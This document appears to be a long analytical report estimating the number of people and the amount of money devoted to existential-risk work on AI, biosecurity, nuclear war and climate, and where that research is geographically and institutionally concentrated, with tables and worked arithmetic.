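The closest thing to a census is *X-Risk Roll Call*, a list on LessWrong last updated on 28 June 2013. It gives the education of 68 people, to help newcomers decide what to study. Thirty-six had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California. Another 13 were at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 12 at the Skoll Global Threats Fund and 6 at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. The remaining person was Shane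 Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. At least 29 had doctorates, in subjects from mathematics to geography. The list's compiler was surprised to find several lawyers and economists, and some people with no more than an undergraduate degree.

The list doesn't show how many people worked on the subject full-time, because it includes interns and associates. Readers suggested adding Martin Rees, the judge Richard Posner and others who had written books about human extinction, but the compiler wasn't sure that one or two works on the subject should be enough to include someone. The list also has no section for organisations that work on nuclear weapons, so a count that included them would have been well above 68 even in 2013.

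### Biological risks

By one count from 2026, about 160 people work full-time on reducing existential risk from biology. The person who made the count works for a funder of such projects, so they probably know most of the organisations but could easily miss people whom private donors don't pay, such as government scientists. The count was also part of an appeal for recruits, which a small number makes more persuasive.

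The figure of 160 is a headcount, not a number of full-time equivalents. It excludes people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job, and people whose work helps but isn't directly aimed at the worst cases. It includes staff of organisations devoted to those cases, even if they care more about other benefits of the work.

An earlier estimate was fewer than 100. The two may define the work differently, but the field has probably grown as well. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy reports that its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million so far in 2026. Shared among 160 people, this year's grants would come to

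$150 million ÷ 160 ≈ $940,000 each

which is far more than a salary. Some of the money presumably pays for equipment, such as stockpiles of protective masks, and some will last for several years. But some must be for people whom the organisations have yet to hire, so the count may already be out of date. An upper figure of 300 for the end of 2026 would allow for new staff and for the part-time people the count left out.

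Even 300 people would leave few to work on each problem. For example, only about 10 work full-time on policy and other efforts to prevent mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, 38 scientists warned in December 2024 that such bacteria could evade immune defences and cause mass extinctions.

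### Nuclear war

The estimates for nuclear war differ about two-hundredfold. Both come from 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, a careers guide that uses data from around 2024.

The higher estimate starts with money. 80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. Most of this goes towards keeping the weapons away from terrorists and from countries that don't have them, and little towards preventing a war between nuclear powers. 80,000 Hours therefore treats it as equivalent to $1 billion of well-aimed spending, and divides this by a salary:

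$1 billion ÷ $50,000 = 20,000 people

80,000 Hours calls this division crude, and the result is not really a headcount. If governments spend $10 billion, they employ people with all of it, not just with the tenth that 80,000 Hours considers well aimed. Dividing the full $10 billion by $50,000 gives 200,000 people. But $50,000 is too little to cover an American official's salary, pension, office and equipment. At $150,000 per person, the discounted $1 billion would pay for only about 6,700 people. The estimate therefore varies thirtyfold depending on whether the discount is applied and how much each person is assumed to cost.

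It is also hard to say who reduces nuclear risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, spends most of its budget on modernising them. An engineer on that programme might be helping to deter a war or making one more dangerous, and 80,000 Hours considers the effect unclear. Anyone making a broad count has to decide whether to include the many people who do such work.

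The lower estimate covers people outside government. Three of the largest non-governmental organisations working on nuclear risk, the Arms Control Association, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Ploughshares Fund, have about 70 staff between them. 80,000 Hours guesses that about 30 more people work on nuclear risk in the effective altruism community, for a total of about 100. The 70 staff include editors and fundraisers, so the number of researchers is smaller.

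Those three organisations are only part of the sector. Philanthropists spend around $30 million a year on nuclear security, which would support about 200 people at $150,000 per person. A narrow count could therefore range from 30 people, if limited to effective altruists, to about 200, if it includes everyone philanthropists pay to work on nuclear weapons. Using the higher figure means counting the prevention of nuclear war as explicit work on global catastrophe, even when the people doing it never use that phrase.

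80,000 Hours' method for the broad count can also be applied to biology. Its older profile, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, puts spending at about $1 billion a year after adjusting for quality, which gives another 20,000 people at $50,000 each. The adjustment matters even more here, because the newer pandemics profile cites an estimate of $130 billion for global spending on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks, which would pay for 2.6 million people at the same rate. That isn't a believable headcount either, since the money also buys vaccines, tests and hospital supplies.

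### The general institutes

Sundaram and Mani list 51 organisations whose work touches on existential or global catastrophic risk, but they don't say how many people work at each. They consider only four university institutes to be mainly devoted to these risks: CSER at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (which has closed), a graduate school at Kyoto University and a centre at Peking University. The two Asian entries are doubtful, because they write in the main text of their review that no institution in Asia focuses explicitly on either kind of risk.

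Another 14 university institutes have existential risk as one focus among several, including the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins and the Stockholm Resilience Centre. Sundaram and Mani don't divide the independent organisations by focus, and their list includes both the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the World Economic Forum. Counting everyone at the Forum would add far more people than the small institutes do.

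Seven of the 51 seem to be active, mainly devoted to these risks and not concentrated on a single hazard. They are CSER, the two Asian centres, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Global Challenges Foundation, ALLFED and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a think tank with a Latin American focus. There is no published total for their staff. As a stand-in, one can borrow the average size of the organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which is

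1,100 FTEs ÷ 116 organisations ≈ 9.5

Ten FTEs at each of the seven institutes would make 70. Halving and doubling this gives a range of 35 to 140. The estimate is weak because a centre in Cambridge or Kyoto may not resemble a typical AI safety group. The institutes' current staff lists would give a better one.

Extreme climate risk also lacks a published headcount. The literature suggests that few people specialise in it. Jehn and colleagues put slightly fewer papers in their climate cluster than in the one on AI, which had nearly 40 in 2023. If each climate paper took one person a year, the cluster would amount to at most about 40 FTEs. Some of the researchers already work at the seven institutes, and many of the papers aren't about the worst outcomes, so the number of additional specialists could be close to zero.

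### Affiliates and authors

Adding up staff lists counts some people twice. Luke Kemp, for example, gives two affiliations on the paper by Jehn and colleagues, one at CSER and one at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study in the United States. If both institutes listed him, the total would include him twice.

Affiliates can make up much of an institute's list of researchers. In 2022 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence listed 21 research fellows, many of whom worked at other organisations. A reader noticed that one of the five people on the centre's most relevant page was already counted in McAleese's figure for CSER.

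Adding up the figures for different risks can also count people twice. McAleese's 2022 list included AI researchers at CSER and the Future of Life Institute, so adding all of CSER's staff to the AI figure counts some of them twice. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is both on Sundaram and Mani's list and among the three nuclear organisations with 70 staff. The cleanest solution is to list people by name and divide each person's time so that it totals at most one FTE.

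Counting the authors in a bibliography would remove the duplicate names but create worse problems. The paper by Jehn and colleagues has nine authors, one of whom works at the Netherlands Institute for Radio Astronomy, and an author count would treat all nine as members of the field because of that single paper. It would also give a prolific author such as Seth Baum the same weight as someone who mentions existential risk once in passing. Jehn and colleagues find that a small group of authors writes many of the articles, so most names on the list would belong to people who contribute very little.

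A bibliography also includes people who have left the field, such as someone who wrote one article in 2009 and isn't on any organisation's staff in 2026. It can miss people who work full time on reducing risk but never publish, such as someone who organises a stockpile of masks.

Counting papers is a slightly better way to estimate research effort than counting authors. About three quarters of the roughly 150 documents published in 2023 were outside the AI cluster. If each took six to twelve person-months, they represent roughly 55 to 110 FTEs of research. That is less than the published count for biological risk alone, which is plausible because much of the work in that area is engineering, policy and advocacy.

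### Adding it up

The table combines these estimates with those for AI from the previous section. The narrow columns refer to the end of 2026, except for the nuclear figures, which are about two years older.

| FTEs | Narrow, low | Narrow, high | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Biological risks | 160 | 300 | 20,000 |
| Nuclear war | 30 | 200 | 20,000 |
| General institutes, including ALLFED | 35 | 140 | 280 |
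| Extreme climate risk, outside those institutes | 0 | 40 | Left out |
| Total, rounded | 1,700 | 2,700 | 43,000 |

In the broad column, the AI figure represents 80,000 Hours' estimate of a "few thousand people". The figure for general institutes adds ten FTEs for each of the 14 university institutes that treat existential risk as one focus among several. The column omits climate change because climate research is so large that it would dominate the total.

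The total depends most on whether it includes people who work on nuclear and biological threats for governments and public-health bodies. They account for 40,000 of the 43,000 in the broad column, which is 16 to 25 times the narrow total, and the least is known about them. Assuming $150,000 per person instead of $50,000 would reduce the broad total to about 17,000, while removing the quality adjustment for nuclear spending alone would raise it above 200,000. I think the broad count can't be stated more precisely than "tens of thousands", and even that depends on 80,000 Hours' guess about how much of the spending is well aimed.

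The narrow total varies much less. The range for AI accounts for 500 of the difference between the low and high columns, about as much as the ranges for all the other risks together. If the true figure for the seven institutes were three times the guess, the high total would rise by 280, or about a tenth.

On these figures, 69% to 90% of the people explicitly working on existential risk work on AI. But the AI cluster has only about a quarter of the publications, partly because keyword searches miss much AI research. AI would still make up more than half of the narrow total after removing several hundred people from its headcount to allow for those who work on other problems.

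## How much money is spent on existential risk each year?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord wrote that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure its own technologies don't destroy it. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* repeated the comparison in March 2020, and NTI's *Risky Business* describes Ord opening a seminar with it at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation.

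According to Ord's notes to the book, the world's ice cream market was worth about $60 billion in 2018, while spending aimed at reducing existential risk was on the order of $100 million, about a six-hundredth as much. The spending figure is a narrow count, and an order-of-magnitude guess rather than a sum of budgets.

Ord's other well-known comparison concerns the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* cites the book's claim that the convention has four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. The convention's budget was about $1.4 million a year, while the restaurant cost about $2.8 million to run. But the $1.4 million pays only for the small office that serves the treaty, and member states spend far more on their own defences against biological weapons.

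Narrow spending has grown sharply since 2020. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, ten times Ord's figure for all existential risks. Its biosecurity grants this year are more than a hundred times the Biological Weapons Convention's old budget. The ice cream market is still about 30 times as large as narrow spending, if it has stayed at its 2018 size.

A figure for annual spending may cover the budgets of dedicated institutes, philanthropic grants, safety work inside AI companies, or government programmes on particular hazards. Adding all four counts some money twice, because grants pay for most of what the institutes spend.

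### What philanthropists give

Grants are the best documented of the four. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) used them to describe three years of rapid growth, and is the source of an often-repeated figure of about $9 million a year.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, by McAleese, who also made the headcounts of AI safety staff, gives total AI safety funding for 2024 as $111.2 million. McAleese, who last updated the overview in January 2025, went through the main funders' grant records, estimated the rest, and left out work on nearer-term problems such as privacy and fairness. The total includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and about $13 million from funds that AI companies set up or helped to pay for. The remaining $88 million or so came from philanthropists. In a comment on the overview, a reader projected $189 million for the same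 year, partly because the reader added $30 million for the companies' own safety teams and $20 million for a British government taskforce.

The largest item in McAleese's total is $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has since published two other figures for 2024: $46 million for technical AI safety, in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building together, in a later post. Replacing the $63.6 million with the $168 million would raise McAleese's figure for philanthropic giving in 2024 from $88 million to about $193 million.

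The figures for 2025 vary just as much. Coefficient Giving's AI grants that year were $157 million for technical safety alone, or $351 million on the wider definition. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that funds AI safety projects, gives $409 million. This figure is higher because it combines two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. Comparing the $46 million for 2024 with the $409 million for 2025 would suggest ninefold growth, but the like-for-like figures rose two- to threefold.

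Manifund lists 13 funders, most of them with figures for both years.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A guess, from $130M of grants close to completion in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target from a web page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit, which includes other causes |
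| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | A target, with over $60M raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | Mixed |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

More than a third of the 2026 total consists of targets, limits and guesses from four funders. If the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million in the table, Astralis gave only the $60 million, and Longview and Macroscopic repeated their 2025 giving, the total would be about $1.5 billion.

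Grants for other risks are much smaller. The largest is Coefficient Giving's $65 million for biosecurity in 2025, and philanthropists give around $30 million a year for nuclear security. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, took in $10.8 million for its catastrophic-risk programme in 2025. Together these come to about $106 million, which brings total philanthropic giving for existential risk that year to roughly $670 million, 84% of it for AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its money in nearly the same way. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the fund's grantees by their websites and finds that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

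For 2026, with biosecurity grants above $150 million, the total for all risks should be between $1.7 billion and $2 billion.

### Commitments are not spending

All these totals record what funders promised or approved, which can differ greatly from actual spending that year. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Counting both grants in full in 2026 adds $138 million to that year's total, while spreading them evenly over their terms adds about $58 million.

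Large grants also distort early annual figures for the field. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events and grants up to June 2026, Open Philanthropy gave $43.2 million for technical safety in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI. The $55 million that founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology covered five years, an average of $11 million a year.

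The distortion is worst when giving is growing fast. Suppose that grantees spend half of each year's commitments from Coefficient Giving in the same year and half in the next. Its AI money in use would then be, in millions,

2025: (168 + 351) ÷ 2 ≈ $260

2026: (351 + 1,000) ÷ 2 ≈ $676

so the commitments overstate spending by about a third in 2025 and by nearly half in 2026.

Even an approved grant may not have been paid. The OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes by late September 2026 but had paid out only about $200 million, according to a news report that Manifund cites. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes recommendations, which can change. It cut its 2026 total by about $1.4 million within weeks of announcing it, and publicly withdrew one recommendation after objecting to the recipient's public statements.

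Regranting also inflates totals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and a simple sum would count that money under both names. When the fund closed in August 2026, it sent most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making round that also appears in the table, so the same dollar could be counted three times. The error is small for 2026. Lightcone Commons, Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor and BlueDot Impact (a training organisation that Coefficient Giving supports) expect to give out $68 million between them. Even if all of that were repeated from other rows, removing it would lower the total by less than 4%.

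Public databases also leave grants out. On 1 November 2026, Coefficient Giving's two lists showed $287 million for the year so far, although it had committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, was missing from both lists. Totals also change when entries move between years or categories. For example, one list's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks.

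Manifund runs Trace, a database that tries to include all AI safety grants. It listed $2.8 billion in grants at its launch, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion by November. These totals cover more than twenty years, so they are a poor guide to annual spending. Where a funder publishes nothing, Manifund enters its best guess and marks it as an estimate. For example, itemised grants make up only 9% of the $47 million recorded for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

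### Does the money match the headcount?

Multiplying staff by cost per person gives a check on the grant totals that doesn't depend on funders' records. McAleese's funding overview uses $100,000 as an example of a researcher's salary. An organisation also pays for taxes, insurance, offices and computing, and tax returns put total expenses at 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. A researcher therefore costs $160,000 to $330,000 a year. For the 1,100 FTEs in McAleese's 2025 headcount, that makes

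1,100 × $160,000 ≈ $176 million

1,100 × $330,000 ≈ $363 million

Round figures of $150,000 and $300,000 would give $165 million to $330 million, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact ratios.

Philanthropists don't pay for all of these people. About 105 work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another 125 at the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Employing the other 870 would cost $139 million to $287 million a year.

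| AI safety grants | Total | Per person, for 870 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, McAleese's figures | $88M | $101,000 |
| 2024, with Coefficient Giving's later figure | $193M | $222,000 |
| 2025 | $566M | $651,000 |

The figure in the first row would cover a salary and almost nothing else, so it is too low unless universities and other unlisted sources paid a large share of the costs. The figure in the second row is well within the range, which is a good reason to prefer the funder's later figure.

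The 2025 grants come to two to four times what the staff should have cost. Some of the gap must be money for later years. Some probably paid for things other than staff, since Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. The headcount may also be too low, but that can't be the main explanation, because at $330,000 each, $566 million would pay for about 1,700 people outside companies and governments, twice as many as McAleese found.

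The mismatch is even larger in 2026. The field has perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 FTEs on AI, about 500 of them in companies and government bodies. Grants of $1.5 billion to $1.85 billion would therefore mean at least $1 million for each of the rest. Organisations can't hire that quickly, and much of the money will pay for work in 2027 and later.

If grants had come to less than the cost of the staff, the likely explanation would have been that the total left out some funders, or that some people on the list work on existential risk only part-time. The best way to settle the question would be to add up the expenses on grantees' tax returns, which record actual spending. However, these returns take a year or more to appear, and organisations outside the United States file different forms or none.

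Nobody seems to have added up the budgets of all the dedicated organisations, but the same method gives a rough figure of $175 million to $510 million a year for the 870 people working on AI and the 225 to 680 working on other risks. The organisations' announcements are a poor substitute for budgets. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments that the AI safety laboratory obtained in 2025, but these may last for several years.

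### Safety spending inside AI companies

The companies don't publish safety budgets, so outsiders have to estimate them from staff numbers. McAleese's funding overview multiplies the size of the safety teams by average pay and then doubles the result to cover other costs. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture, a British start-up, this gives $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

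That estimate is now far too low. Safety staff at the large companies number somewhere between McAleese's 105 and Olson's 373, and pay has risen. Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a big AI company. If average pay were between $300,000 and $1 million, the same doubling would give

105 × $600,000 = $63 million

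373 × $2 million = $746 million

The top of the range is twelve times the bottom, and neither figure properly includes the cost of computing. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on how to control very capable AI, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. If OpenAI had kept the promise, the computing might well have cost more than the researchers.

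It is also hard to say which work counts as spending on existential risk. OpenAI developed training from human feedback partly as safety research, but the technique is now a standard way to make chatbots useful. A company that included all such training in its safety budget could report very high spending without doing anything extra to prevent a catastrophe.

Gifts of computing raise a similar difficulty. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing that it valued at $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Over five years that is $50 million a year, but providing the computing may cost NVIDIA much less.

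### What governments spend

*A genealogy of AI safety* records $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million for Canada, $20 million for the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million for Australia. These totals for multi-year programmes add up to $309 million, or about $100 million a year if the money covers the three years to mid-2026.

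The same post's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 seems to be wrong. To avoid double counting, the post adds up only individual documented grants. Its total from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026 is $335 million, less than the $519 million that Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2024 and 2025.

Some projects also belong in several categories at once. The UK institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, but doesn't publish how much each gave. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund has a little over $10 million from four AI companies, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Half of the National Science Foundation's first $10 million appears to have come from Open Philanthropy.

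Much more is spent on older hazards than on newer ones. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States alone spent an estimated $27 billion on biodefence in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019. Worldwide, about $130 billion a year is spent on disease outbreaks and about $10 billion on nuclear risk. After 80,000 Hours' discounts for quality, each figure falls to about $1 billion.

### How the total changes

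The table uses 2025 figures where they exist. Grants replace institute budgets in the second row, since they mostly pay for the same work.

| What the total includes | Annual total |
|---|---|
| Budgets of dedicated organisations | $0.2–0.5 billion |
| Philanthropic grants instead | $0.7 billion |
| Plus safety work inside AI companies | $0.7–1.4 billion |
| Plus government AI safety programmes | $0.8–1.5 billion |
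| Plus government work on nuclear and biological risks, discounted | $2.8–3.5 billion |
| The same without the discount | About $141 billion |

A fair narrow figure for 2025 is therefore around $1 billion, most of it for AI, and the 2026 figure will probably be about twice that if commitments count as spending. The broad figure depends almost entirely on the discount applied to nuclear and biological work, and there is little evidence for what that discount should be. Like the broad headcount, the table leaves out climate change.

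### Does low spending show neglect?

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* argues that governments and markets underinvest in protecting future people because those people can't vote or buy anything. As an example, it says that climate change receives over ten times as much investment as engineered pandemics, although 80,000 Hours thinks engineered pandemics could be more destructive.

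One objection to a narrow count is that it ignores most of the protection people already pay for. The world spends $130 billion on disease outbreaks, more than twice Ord's figure for ice cream. Laboratories that track influenza would also help to detect an engineered virus, and factories that make ordinary vaccines could make a vaccine against it. If only 0.12% of the $130 billion helped against the worst pandemics, that would match all of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants so far in 2026.

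80,000 Hours answers that general health spending does little about the most extreme outbreaks, and that few people in biosecurity work on them. This is plausible for protective equipment, since an ordinary health ministry has little reason to stockpile equipment good enough for a pathogen far deadlier than COVID-19. It is less convincing for disease surveillance. A single spending total can't settle the disagreement, which is about how much a dollar spent on ordinary outbreaks reduces the chance of an extreme one.

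The broad reply is weaker for AI, because no older public programme is comparable to epidemic control. But the neglect argument is somewhat weaker than it was here too. Grants have grown roughly tenfold in two years, and Coefficient Giving now says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so another experienced researcher may help the field considerably more than another few hundred thousand dollars.

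## In which countries, cities and institutions is the research concentrated?

Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications that Jehn and colleagues collected. Authors in Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute a substantial number, but few authors work outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Sundaram and Mani found much the same pattern in their Scopus search.

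| Where the authors work | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 64.8% |
| Other European countries | 38.8% |
| Southern and south-eastern Asia | 3.6% |
| South America | 3.4% |
| Africa | 1.1% |

Their searches returned roughly 500 documents, so Africa's share is only five or six papers.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

The five shares add up to 111.7%, even though the table leaves out Canada, Australia, China and Japan, because a paper with authors in several countries counts once for each country. A paper by two people in Britain, one in the United States and one in Germany counts as a whole paper for all three countries. Fractional counting would give Britain half a paper and the other two a quarter each, and the shares of all countries would add up to 100%.

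The 64.8% may count some papers twice. If Sundaram and Mani added Scopus's totals for the two countries, and a tenth of all the papers had authors in both, then only 54.8% had an author in either. Dividing by the sum of the shares also removes the double counting and gives 64.8 ÷ 111.7 ≈ 58%, which is an upper limit because the missing countries would raise the sum. Either way, the two countries produce somewhere between half and two thirds of the literature.

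### What English-language searches miss

Both studies searched for English phrases, which favours countries where researchers write in English. The name of the Latin America-focused think tank Riesgos Catastróficos Globales is Spanish for "global catastrophic risks". A paper with that Spanish phrase in its title would not appear in either search unless it also had an English abstract or keywords. Four of the five leading countries in Jehn and colleagues' collection are mainly English-speaking, which could reflect where the research happens, the search method, or both.

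Combining several databases might not fix this. Sorgatz and Schniedermann match records across databases by DOI and warn that doing so can exclude publications from developing countries, because access to DOI registration is unequal.

Of every 100 papers the search found, about 60 came from the United States and Britain and 40 from elsewhere. For the two countries' true share to be only half, the search would have to have missed another 20 papers from elsewhere, or one for every two it found there. That seems possible, but it would have to have missed far more for either country to be a minor contributor. Including the missing grey literature would probably raise the two countries' share, because much of it concerns AI, and most AI safety organisations are American or British. Repeating the searches in Chinese, Spanish and a few other languages would help show how many papers from elsewhere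 the original search missed.

### Institutes hidden inside universities

Jehn and colleagues also rank universities, but OpenAlex mainly records an author's university and not the institute within it. A paper from CSER therefore counts for the University of Cambridge, as does any paper by a Cambridge lawyer or physician that uses the phrase "existential risk", and the two can't be separated. Independent organisations such as ALLFED and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) don't appear in the ranking.

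Jehn and colleagues identified the main institutes by looking at where the most prolific authors work. Many of them belong to four organisations: ALLFED and GCRI in the United States, and CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute in Britain.

The appendix to Sundaram and Mani's review lists 18 university institutes, of which 11 are American, two are British and five are in other countries. Both British institutes were mainly devoted to existential or global catastrophic risk. None of the American ones is, although many American universities have some people who study the subject.

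### A few prolific authors

Seth Baum of GCRI and David Denkenberger of ALLFED have published the most papers in the collection. Most of the other leading authors write about food security. A small group of people wrote most of the papers in the food security cluster and in the Foundations cluster, where Baum is the dominant author. The other eight clusters have many more authors per paper.

An earlier ranking, *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* (FJehn, 2023), put the same two people at the top. FJehn is the forum name of Florian Jehn, who led the later study. The ranking counted authors in TERRA, the Cambridge bibliography. Of the 25 authors, 14 had an American affiliation and five a British one, together 76% of the list. Two were in Canada, one each in Denmark, Serbia and Sweden, and one had no affiliation. None had an affiliation in Asia, Africa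 or Latin America.

Only nine of the 25 researchers on the list worked at the four main institutes. Because TERRA includes papers that don't use the field's vocabulary, the list also has Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, who study the atmosphere after a nuclear war, and David Morrison, who studies asteroid impacts. A broader definition of the field therefore adds many institutions but almost no countries.

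An author's affiliation does not always show which city they live in. By affiliation, six of the 25 most prolific authors were in the Boulder, Colorado area and three were in Oxford. Two of the six, Toon and Bardeen, worked in Boulder itself. The other four were affiliated with ALLFED, which has its address in nearby Lafayette, but its researchers may not live in the area.

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the list. One argued that it mostly reflects how databases format and tag research. The same method ranked the University of Louisville as the fifth most productive existential-risk organisation, apparently because of a single author, Roman Yampolskiy. The reader also thought that Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher then at Open Philanthropy, had contributed more than many of the people listed. Jehn replied that the list reflects what many volunteers consider part of the field,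 but agreed that it leaves out work outside academia, including much of Cotra's.

TERRA also misses some academic work. It contained only one paper by Jess Whittlestone, who studies AI policy, and Jehn suspected its keywords were the reason. Another reader thought Nick Bostrom had written more than the 15 papers in the count. Jehn accepted that some of Bostrom's papers were probably missing, but pointed out that others were not about existential risk.

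The totals for organisations count some papers more than once, because Jehn added up the papers of everyone at each organisation. A paper by three ALLFED colleagues, for example, counted three times. One reader suggested measuring output per author instead, by dividing the number of papers that come mainly from an organisation by the number of their authors who work mainly there. Jehn thought this was a good point.

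Several readers objected that the number of papers is a poor measure of importance, and one said that some people on the list produce many mediocre papers. An anonymous referee of the 2025 study likewise told Jehn and colleagues that influence was more relevant than output. The published version names Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković as the most influential authors, based on citations and OpenAlex's relevance scores. Bostrom and Ord became known for their work at Oxford. Baum and Denkenberger are not among the three, so the most productive institutions have not been the most influential.

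### Which cities?

In 2021, Cremer and Kemp placed most of the field in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. London now belongs on that list, and Oxford is much less important than it was.

There is no published breakdown by city, but the staff table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* allows a rough estimate for technical AI safety. The 23 active organisations with at least ten full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs) account for 439 of the 604 FTEs in total. The table below groups these organisations by the location of their head office or university.

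| Place | Larger technical organisations | FTEs | Share of 439 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Anthropic, METR, Goodfire, MATS, Stanford's Center for AI Safety and six others | 223 | 51% |
| London | UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Conjecture, London Initiative for AI Safety | 119 | 27% |
| Boston area | Two university research groups | 22 | 5% |
| Cambridge, England | David Krueger's research group | 15 | 3% |
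| Oxford | None | 0 | 0% |
| Elsewhere, or no fixed base | Apart Research, LawZero, groups in Wisconsin and Beijing | 60 | 14% |

The Bay Area would have 37% of all 604 FTEs and London 20%, even if none of the smaller organisations were in either place. The split between the two is uncertain because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have staff in both.

American and British organisations account for 389 of the 439 technical AI safety FTEs in McAleese's count, or 89%, compared with around 60% of existential-risk publications. Technical AI safety therefore seems considerably more concentrated in these two countries than the wider literature. The count certainly omits some Chinese groups, but it would have to omit more than 200 FTEs outside the two countries for the American and British share to fall to 60%.

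Governance and advocacy are more spread out. The largest employer on McAleese's non-technical list is the European AI Office in Brussels, with 50 FTEs. British organisations account for about 30% of the total.

The field's conferences are in the same places as its institutes. Jehn and colleagues mention a series at Stanford and another at Cambridge, and say such events take place almost exclusively in the United States and Britain. They think this concentration has made it easier for researchers to gather but harder for people elsewhere to enter the field.

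### How much do the largest employers dominate?

The five largest employers of technical AI safety staff are the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, METR, Google DeepMind and Apart Research. Their share of the active FTEs is

(50 + 40 + 31 + 30 + 30) ÷ 604 = 181 ÷ 604 ≈ 30%

The 38 organisations with five FTEs or fewer account for 21% of the list's total. On the non-technical list, the five largest employers account for 33% of the 489 FTEs, so the two halves of the field are about equally concentrated.

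The top-five share doesn't show how the other 70% is divided. The Herfindahl index, a standard economic measure of concentration, covers every employer because it is the sum of the squares of all their shares. For the technical organisations it is about 0.032, the same as for 31 employers of equal size, so by this measure no single organisation dominates.

Errors in the smaller entries hardly change the top-five share. For example, an early version of the table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, so its final figure of 30 is doubtful. If the true figure were 10, Goodfire would replace it in the top five with 29, the total would fall to 584, and the top-five share would be 180 ÷ 584 ≈ 31%.

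Errors in the company figures matter much more. Olson's newspaper column put safety staff at about 200 for OpenAI and implied roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, while McAleese counted 85 technical FTEs at all three. With Olson's figures, the five largest employers would be those three companies, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, and their share would be

(200 + 170 + 50 + 31) ÷ (604 − 85 + 370) = 451 ÷ 889 ≈ 51%

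Olson's figures are best read as upper estimates, so 51% is likely too high. But the true share could easily be 40%, in which case the field would depend heavily on a few companies that also build the most powerful AI systems.

Publications show the same companies in the lead. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 AI safety papers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more papers than any other institution. It also measured how well connected each institution was. The strength of the link between two institutions on a joint paper is

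ln(1 + authors from the first × authors from the second)

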